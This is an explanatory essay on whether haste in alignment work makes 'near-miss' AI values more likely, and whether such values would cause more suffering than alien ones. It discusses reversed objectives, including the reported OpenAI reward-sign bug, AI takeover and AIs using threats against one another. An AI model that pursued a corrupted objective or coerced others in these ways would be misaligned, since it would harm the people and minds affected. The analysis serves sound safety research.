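# Rushed alignment work and the risk of near-miss AI values

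## The argument that haste leaves AI almost aligned

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, or goals that are good by human values. These can differ, since makers can intend bad things, but people who discuss alignment usually imagine well-meaning developers and ask what happens if they only partly succeed. This matters most for a future AI more capable than any person or government. Lukas Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, thinks there is a good chance that such a system's goals would be much more stable than any person's values or any constitution. The system might stay in control for millions or even billions of years, and a mistake in its goals would last as long.

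Some writers on extreme future suffering fear that an AI with almost the right values could do more harm than one whose values are unrelated to ours. If so, the worst time to stop working on alignment may be when the work is mostly done, and a rush to deploy AI could make a project stop at that point. The opposing view is that a rush would mostly produce cruder failures, in which the AI eliminates humanity without trying to make anyone suffer.

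### Near misses and wide misses

The goals a mind could have can be pictured as points in a space, with similar goals close together. Human values occupy a tiny region of this space. The paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible, lies far from that region. It has nothing against people, but their bodies and cities contain matter that it could turn into paperclips or factories for making them. Giving it a modest goal may not help. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI told to make just ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can always spend more resources on becoming surer that there are ten.

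A wide miss is an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human values. Such an AI is usually indifferent, giving no weight, for or against, to people or suffering. A near miss is an AI whose values are close to the intended human ones but wrong in some way that matters, such as one that tries to create happy minds but has a slightly mistaken idea of happiness.

Near-miss and wide-miss AIs both work well as machines. The same reading-group summary makes a useful comparison with satellite navigation. A driver who types in the wrong address gets competent directions to the wrong place, while a technician who crosses the wires inside the device probably gets no directions. Near misses and wide misses are both like wrong addresses, at different distances from the right one. A hurried project could also produce the equivalent of crossed wires, an AI too defective to take control of anything, but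 the argument doesn't cover that outcome.

The phrase "near miss" means almost the reverse here of what it means in accident safety, where it refers to an incident that hurt nobody but easily could have, such as two aircraft passing too close. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the topic on the website Reducing Suffering, uses the phrase in its dictionary sense of something that falls just short of success, which may be catastrophic with a powerful AI.

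The boundary between near misses and other bad AI outcomes is not sharp. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016), a report for the Foundational Research Institute, a group concerned with reducing suffering that later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, sorted bad outcomes into three types. "Controlled AI gone bad" covered cases where the makers get exactly the goals they wanted and the goals are bad, as when religious fundamentalists build an AI to punish sinners. "Near misses" covered mistakes by well-meaning makers, and "uncontrolled AI" covered goals nobody intended. By 2018 Gloor was willing to count cases with unethical or incompetent makers loosely as near misses too. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* raises the same worry about bad goals, arguing that an AI faithfully aligned with society's current values could lock in that society's neglect of suffering. The argument about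 haste concerns the narrower case where the makers have decent intentions but the transfer of values goes slightly wrong.

### Why an empty universe could rank higher

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, large compared with the future suffering otherwise expected. Gloor uses this comparison, and Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) starts from nearly the same definition. Others compare it with past suffering. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, requires suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

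An s-risk is different from extinction. An AI might cause both, by killing everyone and then simulating many suffering alien civilizations, or neither, by keeping people as pets in tolerable conditions.

If humanity colonizes space, even a small fraction of lives gone wrong could mean an enormous amount of suffering. Sotala and Gloor, in *Superintelligent AI and Suffering Risks* (2017), cite published estimates that one star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies. If one mind in a hundred suffered, a single star's population would include 10^23 sufferers.

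How bad that is depends on one's ethics. A suffering-focused view holds that preventing severe suffering matters more than creating happy lives. In Gloor's example of a "flawed paradise", most inhabitants are happy, but 1% live in constant misery. Let *k* be the number of happy lives needed, on a given view, to make up for one miserable life. If all the others are happy, the balance for every hundred inhabitants is 99 − *k*. An empty universe has a balance of zero, so it ranks above the flawed paradise when *k* is greater than 99. Someone who counts happiness and misery equally sets *k* at 1 and finds the flawed paradise splendid, while someone who sets *k* at 1,000 finds it much worse than an empty universe.

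Some suffering-focused views have no such exchange rate. DiGiovanni also describes views on which no amount of happiness could justify a net increase in the worst suffering. Another position, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. On either of these, the empty universe is better whatever the proportions of happiness and suffering.

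Gloor says that people with such views should not try to make extinction more likely, but should look for ways of preventing suffering that people with other values can accept. Many people who care a great deal about creating a happy future would also agree that some futures are worse than extinction, and differ mainly over how much suffering it takes to make them so.

Treating a wide miss as an empty universe understates the suffering it could involve, though. An indifferent AI might leave no people alive and still run huge numbers of suffering minds as part of its computations, because they were useful and nothing in its goals counted against them. The argument therefore has to compare the suffering from a near miss with the suffering from a wide miss, and both amounts are uncertain.

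### The three premises

Two more terms are necessary to state the argument. Alignment effort is all the useful work put into aligning a system before it can no longer be corrected, whether people or AI systems do it. Haste means deploying a system after less alignment effort than would otherwise have been made. The argument then runs:

1. The severity premise: near misses contain more suffering, in expectation, than wide misses.
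2. The order premise: growing alignment effort leads from wide misses through near misses to success.
3. The stopping premise: haste makes projects stop among near misses, and not before them.

Therefore haste raises expected suffering.

The argument leaves out a premise it needs. Stopping at a near miss means giving up success, so the argument must also assume that success would contain less suffering than a near miss. Gloor supports this assumption by arguing that an AI with compassionate goals would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid creating minds that suffer. But the assumption could be false. Tomasik points out that a near-miss AI with a distorted idea of sentience might create far fewer sentient beings than a properly aligned one, and so perhaps less suffering. DiGiovanni also doubts that solving alignment would be enough to prevent s-risks.

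A little algebra shows how the parts fit together. Let *S*, *N* and *W* stand for the expected suffering after a success, a near miss and a wide miss. Suppose haste moves an amount of probability *a* from success to near misses, and an amount *b* from near misses to wide misses. (Probability that goes all the way from success to wide misses counts in both.) Then:

change in expected suffering = *a*(*N* − *S*) − *b*(*N* − *W*)

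The severity premise means that *N* − *W* is positive, and the stopping premise means that *a* is large and *b* is small. With made-up suffering values of 0 for success, 1 for a wide miss and 10 for a near miss, haste that moves ten percentage points of probability from success to near misses, and two from near misses to wide misses, raises expected suffering by 0.82. If only the sizes of these two shifts are swapped, expected suffering falls by 0.7. Whether haste raises or lowers expected suffering in this example therefore depends on where the hurried project stops.

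That is why critics of the argument usually dispute the stopping premise. They think a hurried project would not get far enough to produce a near miss. One commenter made this point in 2012 under *The AI design space near the FAI*, a draft essay on LessWrong ("FAI" is short for "friendly AI", the usual name at the time for an aligned one). The commenter wrote that people are not intelligent or reliable enough to be sure of getting that close, and will much more probably end up with "one of the AIs that just kill us". On this view, haste is still a disaster for humanity, but not because it leads to a near miss.

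Denying the order premise also leads to the same conclusion. Alignment work might succeed without passing through near misses, or designers might choose a route that stays well away from them. In either case, stopping early would not leave a project with a near miss.

Critics can also reject the severity premise, which many people who take s-risks seriously doubt. Gloor thinks the vast majority of flawed attempts at alignment would produce no more suffering than a typical unaligned AI. The premise can still be true because it concerns an average, which a few terrible cases can raise substantially, but it then depends heavily on how likely those cases are.

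Rejecting the severity premise does not make haste safe. If near misses are milder than wide misses, *N* − *W* is negative and both terms of the formula add to the total, so haste raises expected suffering wherever the project stops, provided success is still the best outcome. Rejecting the premise removes only the special danger of being almost right. The counter-view's appeal to someone whose main concern is suffering therefore also depends on the premise, since a cruder failure can count as the lesser evil only if near misses are worse than wide misses.

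### Where the idea came from

People were raising this worry by 2012. In the LessWrong draft, a game developer compared the region around friendly AI to a minefield and doubted that programmers, who are sloppy even with simple software, could cross it. A reader summarized the argument. As AI designs get closer to friendliness, the reader wrote, they could become much worse for mankind than random AIs that merely kill everyone. Human error makes it almost certain that the result will be either a random AI or a monstrous near miss, so it is not obvious that pushing towards friendliness helps. This argument is close to the severity and order premises, but it relies on ordinary error instead of haste.

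A year later Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised the same matter as an open research question. In *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript published by Open Philanthropy, he asked how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around friendly ones, and how much extra work it would take to get past them. He expected to learn the answer only by trying to build such systems, not through philosophy alone.

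Tomasik's essay refers readers to David Althaus's 2014 explanation of near misses. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Gloor made the wider case for worrying about s-risks. They argued that survival need not mean utopia, and that futures in which humans go extinct could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain. In a report the same year, Gloor advised alignment researchers to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that later progress would be less likely to end in one.

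In the 2017 Arbital entry *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky used "hyperexistential risk" for any AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He expected such AIs to be close to aligned ones because a system that contains a full description of what people value also contains the information needed to work out what they would most hate. He concluded that builders should keep their designs far from any that pose this risk, though he also thought these catastrophes were a much smaller target than ordinary extinction.

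In a 2018 essay, Gloor considered how someone with a suffering-focused view should judge alignment work as a whole. Success would prevent much of the suffering that an indifferent AI might cause, but partial progress could turn wide misses into near misses. Gloor concluded that alignment work is probably good on such views, though the possible results vary widely. In an essay written in 2018 or later, Tomasik described near-miss risk as a curve that rises and then falls as alignment research increases. He had no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall than other outcomes.

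Haste itself gets little attention in these works, but it comes up directly in the comments under *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about safety work that backfires. One commenter recommends Tomasik's essay and adds that the danger grows as the time left before powerful AI shrinks, because people become more likely to try risky "hail mary" alignment techniques. In another comment, the writer asks for a more realistic example of partial alignment causing an s-risk than Tomasik's two, and doubts that doing, say, 95% of the necessary research would be reasonably likely to lead to either.

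## Whether almost-right values cause more suffering than alien ones

Near misses could differ greatly in how much suffering they involve. In one of Tomasik's two examples, an AI tries to make everything as bad as possible. In the other, it fills the universe with minds that turn out to be unwell. Other writers have added cases where the AI lacks one important value, serves cruel people or attracts threats. The severity premise compares averages, so no single example can settle it, and indifferent AIs might also cause a lot of suffering.

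### A reversed objective

In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls the first example SignFlip, a toy case he describes as "hopefully unrealistic". An AI contains a perfect representation of human values, V, which is a function that gives higher numbers to futures that are better by human standards. People tell the AI to maximize V, but a cosmic ray (a particle from space that can change a bit in a computer's memory) turns V into −V. Maximizing −V means minimizing V, so the AI now works towards the worst future it can reach.

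A paperclip maximizer with the same fault would only get rid of paperclips. The damage in SignFlip comes from the quality of the alignment work, because a more precise description of human values is also a more precise description of what to destroy. If campaigners had persuaded people to care about insects, and V included that concern, the reversed AI would torment insects too. DiGiovanni argues more generally that most possible goals give no weight to suffering, so most alignment failures won't produce an AI that tries to increase it. But training that almost succeeds makes the AI take suffering into account, and a fairly small error could then lead it to increase suffering.

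Error-correcting memory would correct errors caused by cosmic rays. Tomasik worries slightly more about human mistakes, such as dropping a minus sign, as he used to do in college physics problems. He gives an example from the 2016 US presidential election. John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, received an email saying that hackers had tried to get into his account, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. A staff member who meant to type "illegitimate" called it "a legitimate email", and attackers got into the account. Tomasik points out that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

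In 2019 a bug reversed the objective of a language model OpenAI was training, according to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that. A reversed reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped a second term, which kept the output close to natural language. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. A partial reversal can also come from bad training data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models (models that score answers) trained on harmful advice in one field came to score harmful answers higher in other fields.

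A commenter in the forum thread *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* thinks the probability of a reversal in an AI that could take over the world is close to zero, because everything about the AI except one bit would have to be nearly perfect. Without a correct description of human values, or without enough skill at optimizing, the AI would use people as fuel and building material instead. The commenter adds that programmers know about sign errors and look for them. Another participant replies by citing the OpenAI bug.

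The bug is good evidence that an accident can produce a coherent reversed objective, and not just a broken system. But producing text that is "maximally bad" by one easily learned standard is very different from finding the worst possible future for all human values. The researchers could also discard the model. An AI trained on a reversed objective from the start would probably behave badly while still too weak to resist correction, so the dangerous cases are reversals that happen late or stay hidden until the AI is powerful.

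In *Hyperexistential separation*, Yudkowsky describes a seemingly obvious patch. The designers add a second term, W, that ranks a certain meaningless code appearing on a piece of paper as the worst possible event. If something then flips the sign of the whole objective, the AI covers the universe with pieces of paper bearing that code, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. This helps only if the error reverses both terms, because reversing V alone would still produce SignFlip.

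### Minds built wrong and minds overlooked

Tomasik considers his second example, MisconfiguredMinds, perhaps slightly more realistic. In it, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. Nothing is reversed, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is a little off, so it builds abnormal brains whose owners live with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik suggests how this might happen. To save computing power, the AI might leave some detail out of its simulated people, who could then develop mental disorders because they aren't quite like biological humans. They might also go mad in surroundings alien to them.

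Each part of such a universe would contain far less suffering than the same part of a SignFlip universe, because the suffering is a mistake and not the aim. The total could still be immense, and it also depends on which minds the AI creates. Tomasik notes that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so the computing power for one simulated human might run 28 simulated cows. Anyone who values a cow at more than 1/28 of a human would count more sentience in a universe of simulated cows than in one of simulated humans, and therefore more suffering if the minds go wrong. Tomasik calls this calculation crude, but it implies that giving an AI wider moral concern could make this kind of failure worse.

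An AI that cared only about reducing suffering, as negative utilitarians do, would avoid MisconfiguredMinds because it wouldn't try to fill the universe with happy creatures. But it would be no safer against SignFlip than a classical utilitarian AI, which counts happiness as well as suffering. Both theories have the same worst outcome, so an AI with either goal would pursue that outcome if the goal were reversed.

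A different mistake is to fix the definition of suffering too early. Gloor, in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, imagines people giving an AI a definition that leaves out minds they would have come to care about after more thought, such as insect-like digital minds. The AI might then run simulations of nature because people find them beautiful, or games full of characters who can suffer, without anyone objecting. An AI with random goals would be just as indifferent to these minds but would have less reason to create them. People value sentient life and activity, so an AI that shares this taste will probably produce more of both.

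Sotala and Gloor raise a related worry about AIs that learn human values from the historical record. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought avoiding the "improper" dreams it might cause was more important than avoiding the pain. A flawed learning process could give values like this too much weight, or pick up the human tendency to celebrate cruelty. Sotala and Gloor conclude that small changes to a plan for utopia could cause much more suffering than an AI with completely different goals would.

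### One missing value

Some near misses are terrible without involving much suffering. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, so it gives people the same "best" day over and over forever. They regard this as a catastrophe, and most people would probably agree, but someone whose main concern is suffering might well prefer it to the alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares don't find the scenario plausible, because engineers who could give an AI every value except novelty would almost surely also be able to stop it from acting before they had finished.

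Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways an AI that cares slightly about people could go wrong. It might grant every wish, so that humanity dies out the first time somebody wishes for that. It might satisfy people's spite and desire for revenge along with their kinder preferences, filling the world with pain. It might put digitized humans in a simulated environment and leave them alone, and the first ones to master the environment would become permanent dictators. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and expect reality to be stranger.

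These examples vary widely in how much suffering they involve and how much space they take up. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the hope that an AI might spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on people. If those people were miserable, their suffering would still be an atrocity, but the AI's activities in the rest of the universe might easily cause more. An AI whose main aim is to create human-like minds is much more worrying in this respect than one for which people are only a minor concern.

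### Cruel controllers and threats

An AI may also do exactly what its controllers want when they want something bad. Gloor's examples are a hateful ideology that comes to power and a distorted libertarianism that gives every person, including sadists, an astronomical share of resources to use as they like. Sotala and Gloor think that giving every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, would practically guarantee widespread cruelty. DiGiovanni adds that sadism and psychopathy tend to come with a talent for manipulation, so people who want others to suffer may be unusually good at gaining power.

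Controllers can cause suffering through carelessness as well as cruelty. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that follows classical utilitarianism literally and accepts an estimate that 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second that space colonization is delayed. The AI might send out robots that suffer rather than take the time to design ones that don't.

These cases give little support to the argument about haste, because a cruel or careless controller could do all this with a perfectly aligned AI. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* accordingly treats flawed values as a separate category of risk, alongside misuse and misalignment. If such controllers are likely, expected suffering is higher after both technical success and a near miss, and stopping early is less harmful than it seems.

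Threats against an AI raise a similar problem. If an AI with human values competes with AIs that don't share them, its rivals might threaten to do things that are bad by human standards unless it gives up resources. Yudkowsky points out that the most effective threat against an AI is to bring about the outcome its values rank lowest. Threatening to torture people would get nothing from a paperclip maximizer. But a fully aligned AI would be as vulnerable to these threats as a near miss, and perhaps more so. They are therefore a reason to fear giving an AI human values in a world with hostile AIs, whether or not those values are slightly wrong.

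### What an indifferent AI might do

However, an AI might also cause suffering without caring about it either way. Sotala and Gloor first consider the AI's own workers, which could be robots or programs. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and the fact that it evolved suggests it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI that needed huge numbers of workers might therefore build them with something like pain, if that made them most efficient.

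The workers might feel fear and distress but hardly any joy. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as when fear makes people flee, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might find the specific responses useful but have little use for workers who develop their own skills and friendships.

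In *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), a Future of Life Institute podcast, Sotala compares factory farming with a world run by an AI that lacks anything like empathy. People cause animals to suffer on farms, but many others object and work hard for reform. In the AI-run world, there would be no such opposition.

Simulations are another possible source of suffering. An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study their psychology in various situations, and then delete them. It might also rerun the evolution of life to estimate how common alien civilizations are and how they behave, repeating the suffering of wild animals each time. Gloor admits that whether digital minds can be sentient is controversial, but thinks that even a 5% chance would matter a lot when the numbers are so large.

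Conflict between AIs could add to the total suffering. DiGiovanni argues that AIs with different goals might cause suffering as a tactic, even if none of them wants it for its own sake. They would all do better to compromise, but rational people also have reasons to avoid wars and sometimes fail. Gloor suggests that competition might also create more sentient programs, because an AI with rivals has to keep modelling them and reacting quickly.

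On the other side, an indifferent AI's universe might be mostly lifeless machinery. Tomasik says in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay that once the paperclip factories are running, they may need only simple, inflexible parts and a few intelligent supervisors. Precise simulations would also be limited, because simulating a planet would probably take a computer at least as large as the planet. An AI with billions of planets could therefore simulate at most billions of worlds at that level of detail. Rougher simulations would take less computing power, but it's unclear how much detail suffering requires. If even simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI will accidentally create more programs that do.

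Tomasik tried to compare the suffering from an indifferent AI with that from an AI guided by human values, using numbers he openly made up, in arbitrary units. His comparison leaves out near misses.

| Source of suffering | Indifferent AI | AI guided by human values |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workers and internal programs | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | 10 | – |
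| Preserving and simulating wild nature | – | 3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for themselves | – | 100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | 15 |
| Unknown ways to enlarge the physical universe | 100 | 70 |
| Unknown ways to reduce suffering | – | −50 |
| Total | 210 | 228.2 |

The totals are nearly equal, and Tomasik calls the error bars huge, so the difference between them is not meaningful. The table is still useful because it shows how the comparison could go either way. Empathy makes human experiments less painful, but people also want many more conscious simulations, some of which might contain horrific experiences. Without the two speculative rows about unknown discoveries, the totals are 110 and 208.2, and the AI guided by human values looks considerably worse.

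The 210 for the indifferent AI is the important number for the severity premise. If that figure is even roughly right, a near miss has to involve a great deal of suffering to be worse than a wide miss, so showing that near misses could be awful isn't enough to support the premise.

### One chance in a million

Tomasik gives a short calculation that might show that near misses meet this threshold. Suppose that without any concern for suffering in an AI's goals, expected future suffering is one millionth of the maximum possible. Adding such concern could at best prevent that millionth, but if the AI's goals were reversed, it would produce the maximum. So if the chance of reversal is greater than one in a million, adding the concern does more harm than good in expectation.

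The calculation depends on the assumption that suffering will be rare compared with how much is possible. Someone who wants more of a rare thing loses little if an AI reverses that goal. Most futures will contain hardly any paperclips, so an AI that destroys paperclips takes almost nothing from a person who loves them. Someone who wants less of a rare thing, such as suffering, gains little if the AI shares that goal and could lose an enormous amount if the AI reverses it.

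Tomasik was asking whether it's good to spread concern for suffering, but a small change makes the calculation fit the severity premise. Let *w* be the expected suffering after a wide miss, as a fraction of the maximum, and let *p* be the share of near misses that are full reversals. Suppose every other near miss is exactly as bad as a wide miss. Then:

expected suffering after a near miss = *p* + (1 − *p*)*w*

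When *p* and *w* are both very small, the average suffering after a near miss is about 1 + *p*/*w* times the suffering after a wide miss. If both are one in a million, near misses are about twice as bad on average. With the same *w*, they are about eleven times as bad if *p* is one in a hundred thousand, but only 1% worse if *p* is one in a hundred million. This ratio affects how strong the case against haste remains when we are unsure how close hurried projects would get to the right values.

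Near misses other than reversals might also be milder than wide misses. If they contained half as much suffering, reversals would still only have to make up about one in two million near misses to raise the average to that of wide misses.

This calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows. The one-in-a-million figure for default suffering is only an illustration. If the real figure is one in a thousand, the chance of reversal needed to match it in expectation is a thousand times greater. The calculation also assumes that a reversed AI would cause the maximum suffering. An AI with a poor description of human values, or with limited skill, might cause only 1% of it, which would raise the needed chance from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The objection that a reversal needs everything else to be nearly perfect is therefore a reason to lower two estimates, the probability of a reversal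 and the suffering that a less perfect one would cause.

Letting very unlikely events decide the matter also raises a more general problem. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, host Lucas Perry describes a stranger who demands a million dollars and threatens to simulate 10^40 suffering minds if he doesn't get it. Perry thinks the threat is too unlikely to be real to bother with, although multiplying its probability by the number of minds might suggest paying. A reversed AI is more credible than the stranger's threat because it has a known mechanism and a small precedent. But nobody has a good way to tell whether its probability is one in a hundred thousand or one in a hundred million, and those probabilities lead to very different conclusions.

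Gloor tentatively argues against dismissing rare events, because the severity of future suffering might follow a power law, as deaths from wars and epidemics may, with a few extreme events accounting for most of the total. If so, we can't infer much about the average near miss from the fact that most look tolerable. The same pattern could apply to wide misses, whose average might also depend on a few terrible wars between AIs or some enormous programme of simulations.

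Neither Gloor nor Tomasik claims that the premise is established. Gloor uses "aligned-ish AI" for all the outcomes that alignment work makes more likely, including the very good ones people intend and unintended ones that are neutral or very bad. He thinks only a small minority of the flawed outcomes would contain more suffering than a typical unaligned AI causes, but these could be exceptionally bad. In a later post, *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks*, he still finds it hard to say whether more alignment work raises or lowers these risks overall.

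Tomasik thinks it's "not obvious" that near misses are worse in total than either wide misses or success. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the very worst agony, such as torture or being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximizer would simulate these things if doing so were useful. He thinks near misses might still be worse on average because of SignFlip and more realistic AIs similar to it, which could be bad enough to matter even at very low probabilities. Nobody has described those more realistic AIs in much detail. Without them, the severity premise has to rest on milder near misses, and the case that these are worse than an indifferent AI is much weaker.

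## How near-miss risk rises and falls with alignment effort

Even if near misses are worse than wide misses, the effect of haste depends on how likely each is after a given amount of alignment work. Tomasik, in his essay on Reducing Suffering, compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve. A government collects nothing at a tax rate of zero, and nothing at 100% if nobody will work for no pay, so revenue peaks somewhere in between. Similarly, near-miss risk would be basically zero with no alignment research, because nobody would have pointed the AI towards human values. It would also be zero with perfect research, because the AI would be fully aligned. The risk peaks somewhere between these extremes. More research makes a near miss more likely before the peak and less likely after it.

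Tomasik warns that the vertical axis of this curve shows only near-miss risk, not other kinds of suffering risk. Near-miss risk falls on both sides of the peak, because more alignment work replaces near misses with successes and less work replaces them with wide misses. The total expected suffering could be very different in these two cases.

Tomasik draws the curve without numbers. A simple model with made-up ones makes it easier to see how much the warning matters.

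### A model with two thresholds

In a 2014 essay published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers problems so unfamiliar that we don't know how hard they are even to within a factor of ten. One of his examples is writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but we could estimate the cost fairly well. He assumes that spending a threshold amount of resources, *D*, solves such a problem completely, and that spending less achieves nothing. Since nobody knows *D* in advance, the estimated chance of success still rises smoothly with the resources spent.

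A model of near misses needs a second threshold. Suppose an AI's values come close to human ones when alignment effort reaches *D*, and become right when it reaches *kD*, where *k* is greater than 1. (This *k* is a ratio of efforts and has nothing to do with the earlier exchange rate between happy and miserable lives.) A project that deploys its AI after effort *e* then gets:

- a wide miss if *e* is less than *D*;
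- a near miss if *e* is at least *D* but less than *kD*;
- a success if *e* is at least *kD*.

Let *F*(*e*) be the probability that *D* is no greater than *e*. This is the chance of getting at least close. Success requires *D* to be no greater than *e*/*k*, which has probability *F*(*e*/*k*). Subtracting one from the other gives:

P(near miss) = *F*(*e*) − *F*(*e*/*k*)

The near-miss curve plots the difference between the two terms against alignment effort. Both terms are near 0 with very little effort and near 1 with a great deal, so the difference is small at both ends.

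For the numbers, let the median of *D* be 10 in arbitrary units, and let *k* be 4, so that getting the values right takes four times as much work as getting them close. Let *D* have a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for the natural logarithm. There is then a 95% chance that *D* lies between about 1.4 and 71. The probabilities, which may not add to exactly 1 because of rounding, are:

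| Effort | Wide miss | Near miss | Success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Near-miss risk peaks at an effort of 20. A near miss happens when *D* lies between *e*/*k* and *e*, and on a logarithmic scale this window is equally wide for every *e*. The window therefore contains the most probability when its middle on that scale is at *m*, the median of *D*. This happens when *e* = *m*√*k* = 10 × 2 = 20.

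A project that planned an effort of 40 is past the point where near-miss risk peaks, so halving its effort raises the risk from 42% to 51%. Cutting the effort to 10 returns the risk to 42%, and only a deeper cut reduces it below that level. At an effort of 5, the risk is 23%, but the chance of success is 2%, down from 50% at the planned effort.

### From near-miss risk to expected suffering

To calculate expected suffering from these probabilities, we can weight a wide miss at 1, a success at 0.2 and a near miss at *N*. Under the severity premise, *N* is greater than 1.

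The weight for success, 0.2, is a guess, but it is above zero because people could use an aligned AI to do terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligned AI with general intelligence would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* adds another reason, the worry about locking in society's present values.

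With these weights:

expected suffering = 1 − 0.8 × P(success) + (*N* − 1) × P(near miss)

The calculation starts with the suffering expected if a wide miss were certain, subtracts an amount for the chance of success, and adds an amount for the chance of a near miss. The near-miss curve describes only the last term.

| Effort | Suffering if *N* = 1 | Suffering if *N* = 3 | Suffering if *N* = 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
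| 40 | 0.60 | 1.43 | 2.27 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.83 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 1.77 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.44 | 1.89 |

Halving the effort from 40 to 20 raises expected suffering in every column, and would do so for any value of *N*, because it makes near misses more likely and success less likely. Cutting the effort from 40 to 5 lowers near-miss risk by 19 percentage points but also lowers the chance of success by 48 points. Expected suffering then falls only if *N* is greater than about 3.

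Near-miss risk alone is a poor guide. Cutting effort from 40 to 10 leaves it unchanged but moves 42 percentage points of probability from success to wide misses, which raises expected suffering by about 0.33 however bad near misses are.

Whether haste raises or lowers expected suffering depends on the size of the cut in effort, the severity of near misses compared with wide ones, and where the project starts. Halving effort from 20 to 10 lowers expected suffering if *N* is greater than about 2.4, and halving it from 10 to 5 does so if *N* is greater than about 1.3. So the same proportional cut can raise expected suffering for a project with a good chance of success and lower it for one with hardly any.

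Expected suffering peaks at a lower level of effort than near-miss risk, which peaks at 20. The peak in expected suffering is at about 13 if *N* is 2 and 17.5 if *N* is 5, and it gets closer to 20 as *N* grows. This is because cutting effort to just below 20 hardly changes near-miss risk but still lowers the chance of success. Someone who looked only at the near-miss curve would think that a cut from 20 to 18 helped, but it barely changes expected suffering if *N* is 5 and increases it if *N* is 2.

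In the calculation adapted from Tomasik's one-in-a-million figure, *N* reaches 3 when full reversals make up two in a million near misses. Whether the drastic cut looks harmful or beneficial therefore depends on a probability nobody knows.

The model also implies that when *N* is large, some alignment work can lead to more expected suffering than none. With no effort, every outcome is a wide miss and expected suffering is 1. If *N* is 5, effort has to pass 100 before expected suffering falls below 1. Even at an effort of 40, which gives an even chance of success, the work reduces expected suffering only if *N* is below about 2.

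### How uncertain the difficulty is

These results assume that we know fairly well how hard alignment is, and many people who work on it don't think we do. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale of possible difficulty that runs from "trivial" to "impossible", with making steam engines, the Apollo programme and the unsolved mathematical problem P versus NP in between. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document for his Anthropic colleagues, Evan Hubinger (2025) thinks alignment would be near the easy end if people only had to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. But he thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo, and that there isn't much evidence against this.

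*How hard a problem is alignment?*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, tries to quantify the difficulty of alignment using rough estimates from AI chatbots. Making steam engines safe took some 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work over two centuries. Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million, more than a hundred times as much. The post suggests that alignment is probably between the two. In the two-threshold model, the middle 95% of possible difficulties spans only a factor of about 50.

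Cotton-Barratt offers a rough test of whether someone doesn't know the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty, *D*. For any number *X*, they should give *D* at most a 30% chance of lying between *X* and 10*X*. The model fails this test because it gives *D* a 75% chance of lying between 3.2 and 32. It would need a standard deviation of about 3 instead of 1 to pass.

With that much uncertainty and everything else unchanged, the near-miss curve is nearly flat. Near-miss risk is 18% at efforts of 40 and 20, and 16% at an effort of 5. The drastic cut now barely reduces near-miss risk, but it still lowers the chance of success from 50% to 24%. It reduces expected suffering only if *N* is greater than about 16, compared with 3 before.

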